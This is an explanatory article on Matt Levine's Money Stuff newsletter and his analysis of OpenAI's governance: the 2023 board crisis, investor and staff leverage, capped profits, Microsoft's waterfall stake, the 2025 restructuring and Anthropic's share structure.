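# Money Stuff: Matt Levine's newsletter on OpenAI, AI finance and effective altruism

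## The newsletter, its author and its readers

*Money Stuff* is a finance newsletter that Matt Levine, a former merger lawyer and Goldman Sachs banker, writes for Bloomberg Opinion, the commentary section of the news company Bloomberg. It goes out by email each weekday and mostly covers ordinary Wall Street business, such as mergers, bonds, insider trading and lawsuits between hedge funds over the wording of a contract. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has become a regular subject. Levine writes about it largely as he would about any other company with unusual legal documents, asking who can dismiss the chief executive and who gets any profits. He asks similar questions about FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, and about effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can, using evidence and estimates of expected value (the sum of each possible outcome's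 size multiplied by its probability).

### From merger law to a daily email

Levine studied classics at Harvard, taught high-school Latin for a year and graduated from Yale Law School in 2004. Harvard Magazine's *Matt Levine's Bloomberg Finance Column Makes Money Funny* gives the fullest account of what he did next. He clerked for a federal judge in Philadelphia for a year, then spent about two years at Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, a New York law firm best known for its work on mergers. He left for Goldman Sachs in July 2007, and jokes that he is one of the few people who ever went there for shorter hours.

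Levine's desk at Goldman sold equity derivatives to companies. These are contracts whose value depends on a share price. A company might use one to buy back its own stock, or alongside an issue of convertible bonds (debt that the holder can exchange for shares). Often the purpose was to save tax or get better accounting treatment. The job was narrow but involved trading, banking regulation, tax and accounting, and Levine says these are still the things he thinks about.

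It also taught him to explain. In *Matt Levine* (2026), an interview with Emmanuel Olunkwa conducted in July 2025 and published the following March, Levine said that every trade was layered and technical inside the bank, but the team would then fly to "somewhere like Nebraska" and describe it to a company's finance chief in three sentences. If they could not isolate the economic point, the deal did not happen. He said the aim was to find the simplest story that was still true, not to simplify for effect.

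In May 2011, after four years at Goldman, Levine took a much lower-paid job at Dealbreaker, a blog that made fun of Wall Street. Its readers were Wall Street insiders who did not need terms like EBITDA (a common measure of profit) explained, and its commenters bullied weak writers out of the job. Levine has said he began by imitating the blog's main writer, Bess Levin, and the gossip site Gawker, which he used to read obsessively at his desk. His explanation of a huge trading loss at JPMorgan in 2012 was included in the *Columbia Journalism Review*'s yearly anthology of business writing.

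Bloomberg hired Levine in 2013, and his column dates from that year. The newsletter came later, though the introduction to Olunkwa's interview conflates the two. At first he did much the same work as in his old job, writing blog posts and a morning roundup of links with a short paragraph on each. The paragraphs grew longer and more opinionated until, Levine says, it seemed obvious that they should be an email. He had been reading *Today in Tabs*, Rusty Foster's newsletter, and liked how directly it reached its audience. Harvard Magazine dates the first *Money Stuff* emails to around February 2015, which fits Levine's recollection in April 2024 that the newsletter was "almost ten years" old.

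### How an issue works

An issue has about five items, each with its own heading, followed by a list of links to other stories, and can run to about 5,000 words. The issue of February 25, 2026, *Kalshi Found Some Insider Traders*, is typical. Its lead item is about insider trading in prediction markets (exchanges where people bet on events), and the contents line of Bloomberg's *Money Stuff* (2026) lists the other items as "Hedge funds, OpenAI shorts, M&A, Claude". Shorts are bets that a price will fall, M&A is mergers and acquisitions, and Claude is the AI model of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. AI has no section of its own and appears wherever somebody is trading it, financing it or using it at work.

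Levine's best-known device is invented dialogue. In March 2025 he wrote about the American Dream Mall in New Jersey, which has ski lifts, a 14-story waterslide and about five million visitors a year, and whose lawyers were arguing that it was not in operation. He first explained that companies raise outside money for a project and promise to start paying the investors once it is running, but would rather keep the money when that day comes. Then, as Harvard Magazine recounts, he staged a conversation in which the investors point out that the project is plainly selling things and the company replies that, under the fine print, it is not yet in "full commercial operation". The exchange is silly but accurately describes the legal dispute, which depends on how a contract defines one term. The party that owes the money has a reason to read that definition narrowly. Levine uses footnotes for material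 too marginal for the main text.

Levine deliberately put the principle before the news in the mall item. He told Olunkwa that he used to begin with a news item and generalize from it, but now he tends to start from the general principle, write "Anyway …" and quote the story. *Predicting Is the New Public Market*, his column of May 19, 2026, opens in the 1930s, when the problem with American stock markets was that investors had too little information. New rules required companies to publish audited accounts and news of important events if they wanted to sell stock to the general public. A company that did not want the public's money could mostly ignore the rules, but the public had most of the money, so companies that wanted to grow large went public and disclosed. Because the system depends on the public having most of the money, readers can work out for themselves that companies would have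 less reason to disclose if private investors had enough.

He opens columns on AI in the same way. *OpenAI Is Building a Banker* (October 21, 2025) starts with the human banker's job. The classic compliment for a first-year analyst at an investment bank is "detail-oriented", because a new graduate has no brilliant insight into the client and can stand out only by assembling the materials without embarrassing the boss. *Stablecoin Narrow Banking* (January 15, 2026) starts with an ordinary checking account, which is convenient and fairly safe but pays the customer very little. The Kalshi issue instead begins with an anecdote about the investor Bill Ackman, who had publicly suggested that Eric Adams, then trailing badly in the New York mayoral race, should buy contracts that paid off if Andrew Cuomo won, and then drop out.

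Levine often returns to the same subjects. Harvard Magazine lists them by year: crypto in 2020, Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022, Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, and private credit (loans made by investment funds instead of banks) in 2025. He also applies some ideas to many different stories. The most famous is that "everything is securities fraud", which he has explained on the Masters in Business podcast (*MiB*) and elsewhere. When a public company does something bad and its share price drops on the news, shareholders can sue on the theory that the company misled them by not mentioning it earlier, so almost any misconduct can become a case about disclosure. Levine could not explain what a blockchain is every time he mentioned one in the newsletter, so in October 2022 he filled an entire issue of *Bloomberg Businessweek* with a 40,000-word primer, *The Crypto Story*.

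Another long-running theme is that finance builds abstractions on top of real activity, and that the link between the two is often messier than it looks. Levine explained this with coffee in *How to understand money stuff (w/ Matt Levine)* (2026), an episode of the TED podcast How to Be a Better Human. A coffee future is a contract to deliver beans at a later date for a price fixed today. Hardly anyone who trades these contracts wants the beans, but some beans must sit in a warehouse to tie the contract to real coffee. They tend to be old, since nobody is going to drink them. An exchange therefore limited how long beans could stay. People complied by taking the beans out and putting them back in, which reset the time limit but didn't make the coffee any fresher.

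Levine writes about the places where finance breaks down because they are funny and because they show how the connections work. He admits that someone who read only his column might conclude that the whole system is a mess. The same caution applies to his writing on AI companies. He looks for odd structures, so readers can't tell from the column how common they are.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Why So Few Matt Levines?* that Levine's method teaches readers, for three reasons. Lawsuits, prosecutions and deals mostly resolve within a few years, so readers can guess how a story will end and later check the guess. Levine explains events from first principles, such as supply and demand or the incentives of the people involved. The same principles also recur at intervals, which helps people remember them; a single long newspaper investigation, however good, is more like cramming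 the night before a test. Gwern bases this argument on how learning works in general and on personal experience as a reader, and doesn't test what subscribers have retained. The argument suggests that, on AI, the method should work best for OpenAI's lawsuits, contracts and financing rounds, whose outcomes readers can check fairly soon. They may wait a long time to check guesses about the company's promises of a technology that might transform the economy.

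### Readers, influence and the podcast

The available counts do not all measure the same thing. The newsletter had 150,000 subscribers in October 2020, according to a *New York Times* profile by Emily Flitter quoted in *Levine* (Roush, 2020), and about 300,000 by January 2024. Harvard Magazine reported 500,000 readers in July 2025, and the introduction to Olunkwa's March 2026 interview gives only "hundreds of thousands". Subscribers therefore doubled in a little over three years, and the audience has probably kept growing, but the 500,000 figure counts readers and is not directly comparable with the earlier subscriber counts. Some people read the column without receiving the email, and it also runs on the Bloomberg terminal, the data and messaging system on traders' desks.

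Levine assumes that many of his readers know more than he does about whatever he is covering, and he aims to write something that specialists find accurate but that also shows them their own work in a new way. Gwern thinks the most remarkable thing about the audience is how many readers have nothing to do with finance. Levine has also heard from socialists who read him to understand the system they oppose, and he considers that a reasonable motive.

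Other outlets cover the column as news. The *Times* profiled Levine, and Fortune's *What Matt Levine's crypto opus means for the industry* (2022) treated the publication of the crypto issue as industry news. Gwern adds that people leak to Levine, and that phrases such as his "laws of insider trading" are so familiar that readers find much of his material for him. Readers also argue with him. After he wrote about a company that proposed to sell tokens representing gold it would never dig up, several emailed to say that shares in a speculative gold miner are not so different. This is good evidence that people pay attention to the column, but none of these accounts gives a case of stronger influence, such as a board or regulator acting differently because of it. Gwern says it would be no surprise if the head of Goldman Sachs read Levine every morning, but presents this as a guess. Levine is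 modest about his own role, telling Olunkwa that Bloomberg has reporters who investigate fraud and break news, but "that's not me".

Levine also hosts a podcast with Katie Greifeld, a Bloomberg News reporter and television anchor. Bloomberg's *Introducing Money Stuff* (2024), the trailer released on April 13, 2024, described a weekly half-hour show about strange stories from finance, with occasional guests and answers to listeners' questions. The show has kept that format. New episodes appear on Fridays, and nearly all those on Bloomberg's *Money Stuff* episode list for the winter of 2025–26 run between 25 and 32 minutes. The show was still running in the fall of 2026, with guest hosts standing in for Greifeld. It covers AI much as the column does. The notes to the episode of October 2, 2026, on Bloomberg's *Money Stuff* podcast page, list among its topics "potential securities-fraud liability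 for destroying humanity", an extreme version of Levine's oldest theme.

### OpenAI as a structure

OpenAI began as a charity and announced the structure that made it interesting to Levine in March 2019. In *OpenAI LP*, OpenAI (2019) said that it needed billions of dollars for computing and staff and that no existing legal form suited it. The charity became the nonprofit parent of a new for-profit subsidiary, which employed most of the staff and could take investors' money. Each investor's total return was capped, at 100 times the investment for the first round, and anything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board, which answers to a mission and has no shareholders, controlled the subsidiary. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the mission came first, even if it cost them some or all of their stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial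 stake, and those who did could not vote where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict. The cap lasted until October 2025, when OpenAI turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Levine told Olunkwa that putting a nonprofit in charge of a for-profit company "almost guarantees internal friction". He also said that when the board tried to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, the clash of personalities interested him less than the structure that had produced it.

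## Who controls OpenAI: the board, the staff or the investors

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on Friday, November 17, 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four days later, Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Three of Levine's columns from that month, read together, make an argument about the difference between legal and practical control. Legal control is the formal power to appoint directors, dismiss executives and decide for a company. Practical control is the power to block a decision, even without formal authority, by withholding money, staff or computing capacity.

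### The votes and the money

Levine's column of November 20 began with an item headed "Who Controls OpenAI?" He wrote that the board had all the governance rights and the investors had none, but that the investors "have the money." *The OpenAI meltdown shows that when nonprofits and for-profits clash* (Aspan, 2023) quotes the passage at length. The board could control the relevant legal entities forever, but Levine asked what the point would be if everyone had quit to join Altman at Microsoft.

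After Altman's dismissal, Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, announced that it was hiring him and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, to run a new research team. Fortune (2023) reported that most of OpenAI's employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them. One signer was Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had taken part in the dismissal and now said he deeply regretted it.

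Set out as premises, the argument is roughly this:

1. The documents give the board the sole right to decide.
2. The board can't build AGI (in OpenAI's usage, a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) by itself. It needs money, computers and researchers.
3. The people who supply these can take them elsewhere.
4. So if enough of them would rather leave than accept a decision, the board can still make it, but ends up controlling an empty company.

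The investors had accepted the first premise in writing. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) quotes an operating agreement that advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation".

Levine also imagined what would happen if everyone kept to those agreements. In his hypothetical, which the programmer Willison (2023) quoted on his blog, the investors wail but have no legal recourse. The board and its new chief executive write them a check for their capped return, say "bye" and go back to running OpenAI for the benefit of humanity. Its superintelligence solves everyone's problems, nobody needs Microsoft products, and capitalism ends. The story is faithful to the contracts, but its board can dismiss the investors because it already has the superintelligence. The real board in 2023 still needed years of other people's money to build one.

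The first premise is slightly too strong. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* relays an account of Dario Amodei, who later left to co-found Anthropic, negotiating over an earlier Microsoft investment. Amodei's top safety demand was to preserve OpenAI's promise that if a responsible rival got close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and start helping it. Altman agreed, but as the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block any merger. So one investor did have a formal right to block a step that the mission might one day require. Levine's "none" still holds for the powers at issue in November 2023, appointing directors and dismissing the chief executive.

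The third premise was unusually strong at OpenAI because one company, Microsoft, could provide everything the staff would need if they left. Stratechery's *OpenAI’s Misalignment and Microsoft’s Gain* pointed out that Microsoft already had a perpetual license to OpenAI's technology short of AGI, including the source code and the trained models. OpenAI depended on Microsoft for both money and computing, and Microsoft lacked only the people. A charity with many small donors would have had much less to fear. We don't know whether the employees would have left, since the board gave way first, but the argument requires only that the directors believed they would.

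### A mission that might require destroying the company

The investors' money explains why the board lost, but not why a charity's employees would side against their own board. Levine addresses that question in *OpenAI*, his November 21 item, by treating OpenAI as an ordinary nonprofit, though he admits this is arguably silly for an $86 billion startup. A charity's staff usually care more about the mission than its directors do, because they work on it all day and the directors only attend occasional meetings. But the staff also have rent to pay, so if a charity for the homeless has one more dollar to spend, its employees may prefer higher salaries while its comfortable directors prefer more meals. Managing that conflict is part of the board's job.

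OpenAI's version of the conflict was odder. Its mission, as Levine reads it, was conditional: build AGI, but only if it is safe. To be first, the company had to hire brilliant and driven people, who would probably be more enthusiastic about AI than the mission called for. People who were very nervous about AI would probably not get there first. The board's answer, Levine wrote, is to hire the good developers anyway and keep "a watchful eye on them". To the developers, the people watching were outsiders meddling in research and office politics they didn't understand. (Three of the six directors did not work at OpenAI.)

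The employees' letter complained that the board had told managers that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Levine's answer was "Yes!" He argued that if the company's work stops serving the mission, someone has to delete the code and burn down the building. He thought this had to be the board, because the staff are there to do the work and will be too conflicted to destroy it.

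This doesn't mean the board was right that week. Levine tentatively bet on the staff, who knew what they were talking about, even if they also liked building AI. He thought destroying OpenAI would hardly prevent a rogue AI, since competitors would gleefully hire its people. This is a serious problem for the board's case, because the researchers' ability to leave gives them practical control and also means that closing the company may not stop the research. The researchers have become more valuable since. In *The Perfect AI Startup*, Levine (2025) counts them as one of an AI lab's two important sources of value and guesses that each researcher is worth at least $10 million on the market.

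It is hard to tell from the letter what its signers thought about safety, because many of them owned shares in the for-profit subsidiary that they were about to be able to sell at an $86 billion valuation. They had reason to sign whether they were worried about the mission or their own money. The nonprofit parent had few employees of its own to take its side. Fortune (2025) reported that some former OpenAI employees later did, joining charities in 2025 to ask the attorneys general of California and Delaware to protect OpenAI's charitable purpose and block its restructuring. These people had already left, perhaps because they disagreed with the company, so they are not a fair sample of the 2023 workforce. But their request shows that people who had worked at OpenAI could support its mission while opposing its management.

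Aspan cites a comparison by Felix Salmon of Axios that helps explain why the conflict was so sharp. At Patagonia and Novo Nordisk, a company earns money and a nonprofit spends it on something else, so both benefit when the company does well. OpenAI's nonprofit parent, by contrast, was supposed to restrain the technology its subsidiary was selling.

### A veto without a seat

Altman returned to a small initial board. Fortune (2023) listed its members as Adam D'Angelo, the only director to stay on; Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary; and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce. News reports suggested that the larger board to follow would have no investor representatives. A reader of the documents might have concluded that the investors had gained nothing.

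Levine (2023) disagreed in his November 29 column, *The Robots Will Insider Trade*. Investors had found the old board unpredictable, and that board had almost meant its talk of letting the company be destroyed. The new board would know that the company would vanish if the board was "too nonprofit-y". Levine's conclusion was that investors who can block the most important choices in practice have little need for a director of their own.

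Court filings have since added a newly unredacted text thread from November 2023 to the evidence. *‘Strong, strong no'* summarizes the thread, in which Microsoft executives discussed candidates for OpenAI's board and rejected two, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, over concerns about competition in AI. Neither joined the initial board, though this doesn't prove that Microsoft's objection was the reason. If it was, Microsoft had more than a veto, because it had some influence over who would make the decisions. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director with close ties to Elon Musk, made a stronger claim when she testified in Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to The Verge's *Zilis said that the fallout from Altman’s 2023 ouster changed her view* (2026), she recalled Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, describing Microsoft as "below them, above them, around them", which she took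 to mean complete control. Nadella's boast is better evidence than her interpretation, because it suggests that Microsoft knew how much OpenAI depended on it.

Other commentators drew broader conclusions than Levine did. Altman had told Bloomberg that June, "The board can fire me, I think that's important." The philosopher Toby Ord replied in *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* (Guest and Meaker, 2023) that it turned out they couldn't. A host of the Chicago Booth podcast episode *Profit or Purpose* called the board toothless. *In AI, capital wins again*, by the law professor Pistor (2023), argued that a small nonprofit "never stood a chance" when even states fail to restrain capital. These claims are too sweeping. The investors could not prevent the dismissal, and they got Altman back only because the staff were ready to leave too.

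### Whether the firing was about AI safety

The November 21 argument fits a board that stops its researchers because their work has become dangerous, but there is little evidence that OpenAI's board did this. Its public complaint was about candor. Brad Lightcap, an OpenAI executive, told staff that the decision was not a response to the company's safety practices and described a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review later found a breakdown in trust.

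The *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein tried hard to find a disagreement about safety. In a podcast conversation partly transcribed in New Savanna's *The OpenAI Affair and the Nature of Business* (2023), he says that people on both sides told him there wasn't one, and that he didn't believe them at first but was finally convinced.

In the November 29 column, Levine quoted Klein on the board's motives and replied, "Well, sure, but that is a fight about AI safety," though he meant it metaphorically. In Levine's telling, the directors saw that Altman was smarter than they were and had done nothing wrong so far, but they could not fully trust, control or understand him, so they decided to shut him down before he grew too powerful. People who worry about advanced AI say much the same about a machine. Levine apologized for making the joke again but said that events kept making it sharper.

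Mowshowitz quotes a later account in which Altman had promised Brockman and another colleague that he would step down if they both ever asked him to. Brockman called the arrangement informal and altruistic. The board was alarmed to learn that its chief executive had, in effect, appointed his own shadow board. Its complaint, like the joke, is about oversight. The directors were supposed to supervise Altman and could not rely on what he told them. The account doesn't show that they feared any particular AI system.

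If the dispute was about trust, the conflict between mission and staff explains less of the firing than Levine's column suggests, though it may still explain the staff's reaction. The argument about practical control still holds, because the money and the staff could have left whatever the directors' motives were. But the episode was a poor test of how strong a nonprofit board can be. Klein thought the directors had not acted on very strong grounds, and they never gave employees a detailed public reason to stay. A board that could point to a dangerous model might have kept more of its staff.

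### Leaving OpenAI, or buying it

Some of the people who worried about control left to start their own AI companies. Sutskever announced Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, and Amodei had left to start Anthropic three years earlier. The week Sutskever made his announcement, Levine wrote that OpenAI was founded to build AGI safely and free of outside commercial pressures, and that every so often "it shoots out a new AI firm" to do the same, free of the commercial pressures at OpenAI. The premises about money and staff apply to these companies as well, because they still have to pay for computing, whatever their charters say.

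Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs its competitor xAI, tried to buy control of OpenAI. In February 2025, a group he led offered $97.4 billion for its nonprofit parent, saying it wanted to return OpenAI to its charitable mission. Altman declined on X, formerly Twitter, and offered to buy the platform for $9.74 billion (O'Brien, 2025, *Elon Musk-led group proposes buying OpenAI for $97.4 billion*).

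*Sure Elon Musk Might Buy OpenAI* (Levine, 2025) begins with Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Twitter's directors met their bankers to discuss only whether Musk was offering more than the company was otherwise worth. They decided that he was and sold, which made a lot of employees and users sad. That question doesn't settle much for a board like OpenAI's, which answers to a mission.

The bid was still awkward for OpenAI, which had announced a plan in December 2024 to free the business from the nonprofit's control and would have to compensate the nonprofit fairly for what it gave up. Nobody can buy a charity, so Obsolete's *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI* interpreted the offer as a bid for the nonprofit's assets, namely control of the for-profit subsidiary and all the profits above the caps. The offer put a public price on both. Investors were also pressing for a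 quick conversion. According to the same article, those who had put in $6.6 billion the previous October could ask for it back if OpenAI did not finish within two years. Investors' power to withhold money, which Levine had described as practical, was now partly contractual.

The nonprofit's control of OpenAI was harder to price. Michael Dorff of UCLA told Obsolete that if AGI came in five years it might be worth "almost infinite amounts of money", or everyone might be dead, so putting a price on control might not be feasible. Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, questioned giving up control at all, because the nonprofit exists to make sure that AGI benefits humanity and he couldn't see what it could receive in return that would serve this purpose as well as controlling the company building AGI.

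Musk had also sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2024, claiming that OpenAI had abandoned its founding mission. Weeks before the trial, OpenAI accused him of a "legal ambush" for changing what he wanted from the case (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Accuses Musk of ‘Ambush’ as $100 Billion-Plus Trial Looms*, 2026). "It is not okay to steal a charity," Musk told the jury in Oakland, California, on April 28, 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Musk Testifies He’s Suing OpenAI to Stop Altman’s ‘Looting’*, 2026). Two days later, his lawyers failed to object to a document, which opened the door to damaging evidence about his $97 billion bid (Atkins, *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid*, 2026). In May the jury rejected the suit, in which Musk was seeking $150 billion (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

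Morrow, in *A subplot of the Musk-Altman trial*, agreed with Musk that Microsoft should not control the future of AI, but thought Musk had no better idea of who should. In Bloomberg Law's *Musk–OpenAI Fight Signals AI Antitrust Battle* (2026), the legal scholar Prasad Krishnamurthy argues that the founding mission matters less than whether AI companies will come to depend on technology giants for capital and computing, which is Levine's second premise restated as a question for competition law.

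### What the nonprofit kept

On May 5, 2025, after talks with the two attorneys general, OpenAI dropped the plan to end the nonprofit's control, but it still planned to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation and lift the caps on investors' returns. Levine's column the next day was titled *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal* (2025).

This is the best evidence that the side with the money does not always win. Investors had wanted a conversion and could ask for billions back without one, yet officials with legal power over charities changed the plan. In November 2023 nobody with such power had stepped in on the board's side. The investors still gained something, however. Wiblin noted that a funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank looked set to go ahead, which suggested that the investors had cared mainly about removing the caps and getting ordinary shares.

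Wiblin also suspected that the control itself might be nominal, and *OpenAI Claims Nonprofit Will Retain Nominal Control* (Mowshowitz, 2025) reproduces his argument. Until then the nonprofit had managed the business directly, so it could decide whether to release a model or license it to another company, which a shareholder with extra votes can't do. Investors in a public benefit corporation might also sue its directors for neglecting profit. Wiblin pointed out that Brockman had given a related reason in 2019 for not choosing this legal form, which was that OpenAI wanted to write its own binding rules, including full control for the nonprofit. He acknowledged that his reading was cynical and might be wrong.

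OpenAI's lawyers defended the plan in a 13-page letter to California's attorney general on May 15, which Obsolete obtained and covered in *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*. According to the article, the old agreement put duties to the mission before any obligation to make a profit. Under the proposal, the nonprofit would no longer be an active manager but "a shareholder with hiring and firing powers". It could replace directors who neglected the mission, but directors would still have to weigh shareholders' interests while in office. No court has held a Delaware public benefit corporation liable for failing to pursue its mission.

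Mowshowitz found the compromise acceptable in principle if the nonprofit's control was robust. He thought the board could protect Altman if Altman wanted to do the right thing, though he didn't expect it to restrain a reckless Altman. A chief executive who delayed a profitable but dangerous product could tell angry investors that the board and the company's legal purpose supported him. This use of legal control is modest but plausible after 2023, since it doesn't require the board to win a fight with its own management.

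OpenAI completed the change in October 2025 after 18 months of negotiation, according to *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit*. The final terms met part of Wiblin's second objection by requiring the directors to consider only the mission on safety and security questions. These terms might not be permanent. Fortune (2026) quoted a skeptic who would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if the company's structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a reasonable price.

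### Founders who keep control

Companies that came later have tried from the start to keep control away from investors. Levine's *AI Builds Some Pyramids* (June 16, 2026) gives two reasons why AI founders care so much about this. All technology founders love control. AI founders also believe they are creating something uniquely powerful and dangerous, and they don't want it to fall into the wrong hands, by which Levine means BlackRock, the giant asset manager. His example is Musk, who said he was not comfortable "building a robot army" if shareholders could then oust him on the advice of ISS, a firm that recommends how they should vote. OpenAI gave the second reason for having a nonprofit board, which in 2023 thought it needed to restrain the founder, but in the newer argument the founder is the safeguard.

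Anthropic, which went public on November 19, 2026, has a safeguard against its investors, but its founders also hold a great deal of power. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the company's filing creates five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale. One share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to protect the mission, elects a majority of the directors.

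Mowshowitz (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026) concludes that Anthropic's founders will largely run the company indefinitely and that they and the employees together can overrule its trust. Anthropic's staff can help do this by voting, whereas OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign to overrule their board.

Anthropic's investors also have less practical control for now, because the company has already collected their money. By Mowshowitz's count, it has raised $141 billion and has $131 billion left. But it has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing, and he expects it to need more.

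## Who gets OpenAI's profits, and who pays until they arrive

OpenAI still loses money, but its investors, staff and founding charity have negotiated for years over how to divide any future profits. Levine has written about those negotiations and about the deals that finance computer chips in the meantime.

### The cap as a contract

Under OpenAI's capped-profit structure, someone who put $10 million into the first round could receive at most $1 billion, however much the company eventually made. OpenAI negotiated each investor's cap in advance and expected caps in later rounds to be smaller multiples of the investment. Employees' returns were capped too. The nonprofit parent had the right to everything above the caps, which financiers would call a residual claim.

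Altman said in 2021 that the multiple was down to single digits, apparently for new investors. News reports in 2023, which OpenAI did not confirm, said the cap would grow by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate the cap would double in under four years, so investors might never reach it if profits took decades to arrive.

Investors kept the ordinary gains and gave up the extreme ones, an arrangement that would be familiar to anyone from an equity-derivatives desk like Levine's at Goldman. The nonprofit would get very little if OpenAI became just a large software company, and nearly everything if OpenAI's grandest predictions came true. OpenAI wrote in 2019 that, if it succeeded, it expected to create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe investors and staff. An investor who thought this was fantasy gave up almost nothing by accepting the cap.

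### How much of OpenAI did Microsoft own?

By October 2024 OpenAI wanted to replace these claims with ordinary stock. It had just raised money at a valuation of $157 billion. Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion, mostly in exchange for a variable share of profits, so somebody had to decide how much stock that share was worth. In his October 21 column, *Who Owns OpenAI?*, Levine (2024) took the terms from a *Wall Street Journal* report and described them as a waterfall, a contract rule that divides profits in successive layers, with the parties' shares changing from layer to layer.

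| OpenAI's total profits | Microsoft | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| First $194 million | 0% | 100% to earlier investors |
| Next $17.3 billion | 75% | 25% to early investors and employees |
| From there until Microsoft reaches its cap | 49% | 41% to employees, 8% to other investors, 2% to the nonprofit |
| Everything above that | 0% | 100% to the nonprofit |

Levine did not know Microsoft's cap. He doubted that it was 100 times the investment, or about $1.4 trillion, and used ten times, or $137.5 billion, as an illustration. *Who Owns OpenAI?* calculates in a footnote when Microsoft would reach that cap. By the time total profits reach $17.5 billion, Microsoft has received about $13 billion and has another $124.5 billion to collect. At 49 cents of each dollar, that takes a further $254 billion of profit, so Microsoft stops collecting when total profits reach about $272 billion. A year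 later Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, cited the $272 billion as Levine's estimate of how far the old cap went, and thought it too low. The figure is hypothetical, since it depends entirely on the illustrative multiple of ten.

The next table shows how the waterfall divides different amounts of lifetime profit. The Microsoft figures are Levine's, except in the $500 billion row. That row and the nonprofit's column are calculated from his assumptions, including the simplification that the nonprofit gets everything once Microsoft reaches its cap.

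| Total profits | Microsoft receives | Microsoft's share | Nonprofit's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $600 million | 60% | 0% |
| $10 billion | $7.35 billion | 73.5% | 0% |
| $157 billion | $81.3 billion | 51.8% | 1.8% |
| $500 billion | $137.5 billion | 27.5% | 47% |
| $1 trillion | $137.5 billion | 13.75% | 73% |

Both companies hired banks to argue about this. Microsoft's bank, Morgan Stanley, had reason to say that OpenAI's profits would be modest, since Microsoft would then get about 75% of them and could ask for about 75% of the stock. OpenAI's bank, Goldman Sachs, had reason to say that profits would be astronomical and that Microsoft should be happy with 10%. Levine called this a fairly standard negotiation, in which the company wants a high valuation and the investor a low one. Unusually, OpenAI had already warned investors in writing that it was hard to know "what role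 money will play" after AGI. Levine assumed this would be on the first page of Goldman's presentation, and regretted never having told a client the same thing about a derivative. He added in a footnote that Goldman could instead forecast almost no profit, since Microsoft gets nothing from the first $194 million.

To get 51.8%, Levine treated the $157 billion valuation as a forecast of total profits. He admitted that this was crude, and the assumption greatly affects how the value is split. If investors arrived at $157 billion by giving OpenAI a 15.7% chance of making $1 trillion and otherwise expecting nothing, Microsoft's expected value would be 15.7% of $137.5 billion, or about $22 billion, which is under 14% of the total. The nonprofit's would be about $115 billion, compared with less than $3 billion under the simple forecast.

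OpenAI could have become an ordinary for-profit company and left Microsoft's claim alone. But anyone buying its stock would have had to value that claim first, making the stock harder to sell. Levine also expected antitrust law to affect the size of Microsoft's stake. If Microsoft's bankers calculated 54%, he assumed they would lower it to 49%.

Altman owned no equity at the time. In September 2024 news reports said the new company might give him a 7% stake, worth about $10 billion. Altman called the figure "ludicrous" and told employees that investors were pushing for a grant to align his interests with the company's. Levine had already guessed that the idea came from the investors, because the founder of a hot startup is supposed to own stock and care about its price. He then imagined an employee so rich that he offers to work for free. The employee's bosses insist that he take at least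 $10 billion, and he reluctantly agrees. Levine considered Altman the best ever at "business negging", since he had also raised OpenAI's valuation partly by warning that its product might destroy humanity.

Under OpenAI's 2019 conflict-of-interest rules, having no stake in the company helped qualify Altman to run it for a charity, but it made him a risk for someone buying ordinary stock.

### What the nonprofit gave up

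In the October 2025 restructuring, the nonprofit received a 26% stake in the company, which OpenAI valued at about $130 billion. Microsoft ended up with roughly 27%. Microsoft's share is very close to what Levine's waterfall gives at $500 billion, OpenAI's valuation at the time, though his cap was a guess and the match may be luck. The same assumptions would have given the nonprofit 47%. The nonprofit also received a warrant, which entitles it to more stock if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. This restores a little of the old arrangement, in which the nonprofit did best if OpenAI became extremely valuable, but OpenAI did not disclose how much stock the warrant would bring.

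Mowshowitz called the exchange a theft of more than $250 billion and possibly more than $500 billion. He argues that most of the money OpenAI might ever make lies in futures where its profits exceed $1 trillion, and that the old caps gave nearly all of that to the nonprofit. Brockman once said that success would mean "all but a fraction is returned to the world." Mowshowitz also quotes a calculation, based on work by the economist Anton Korinek, that values OpenAI at $30.9 trillion and leaves Microsoft with less than 1% of it. He calls the calculation deeply silly but agrees with its direction.

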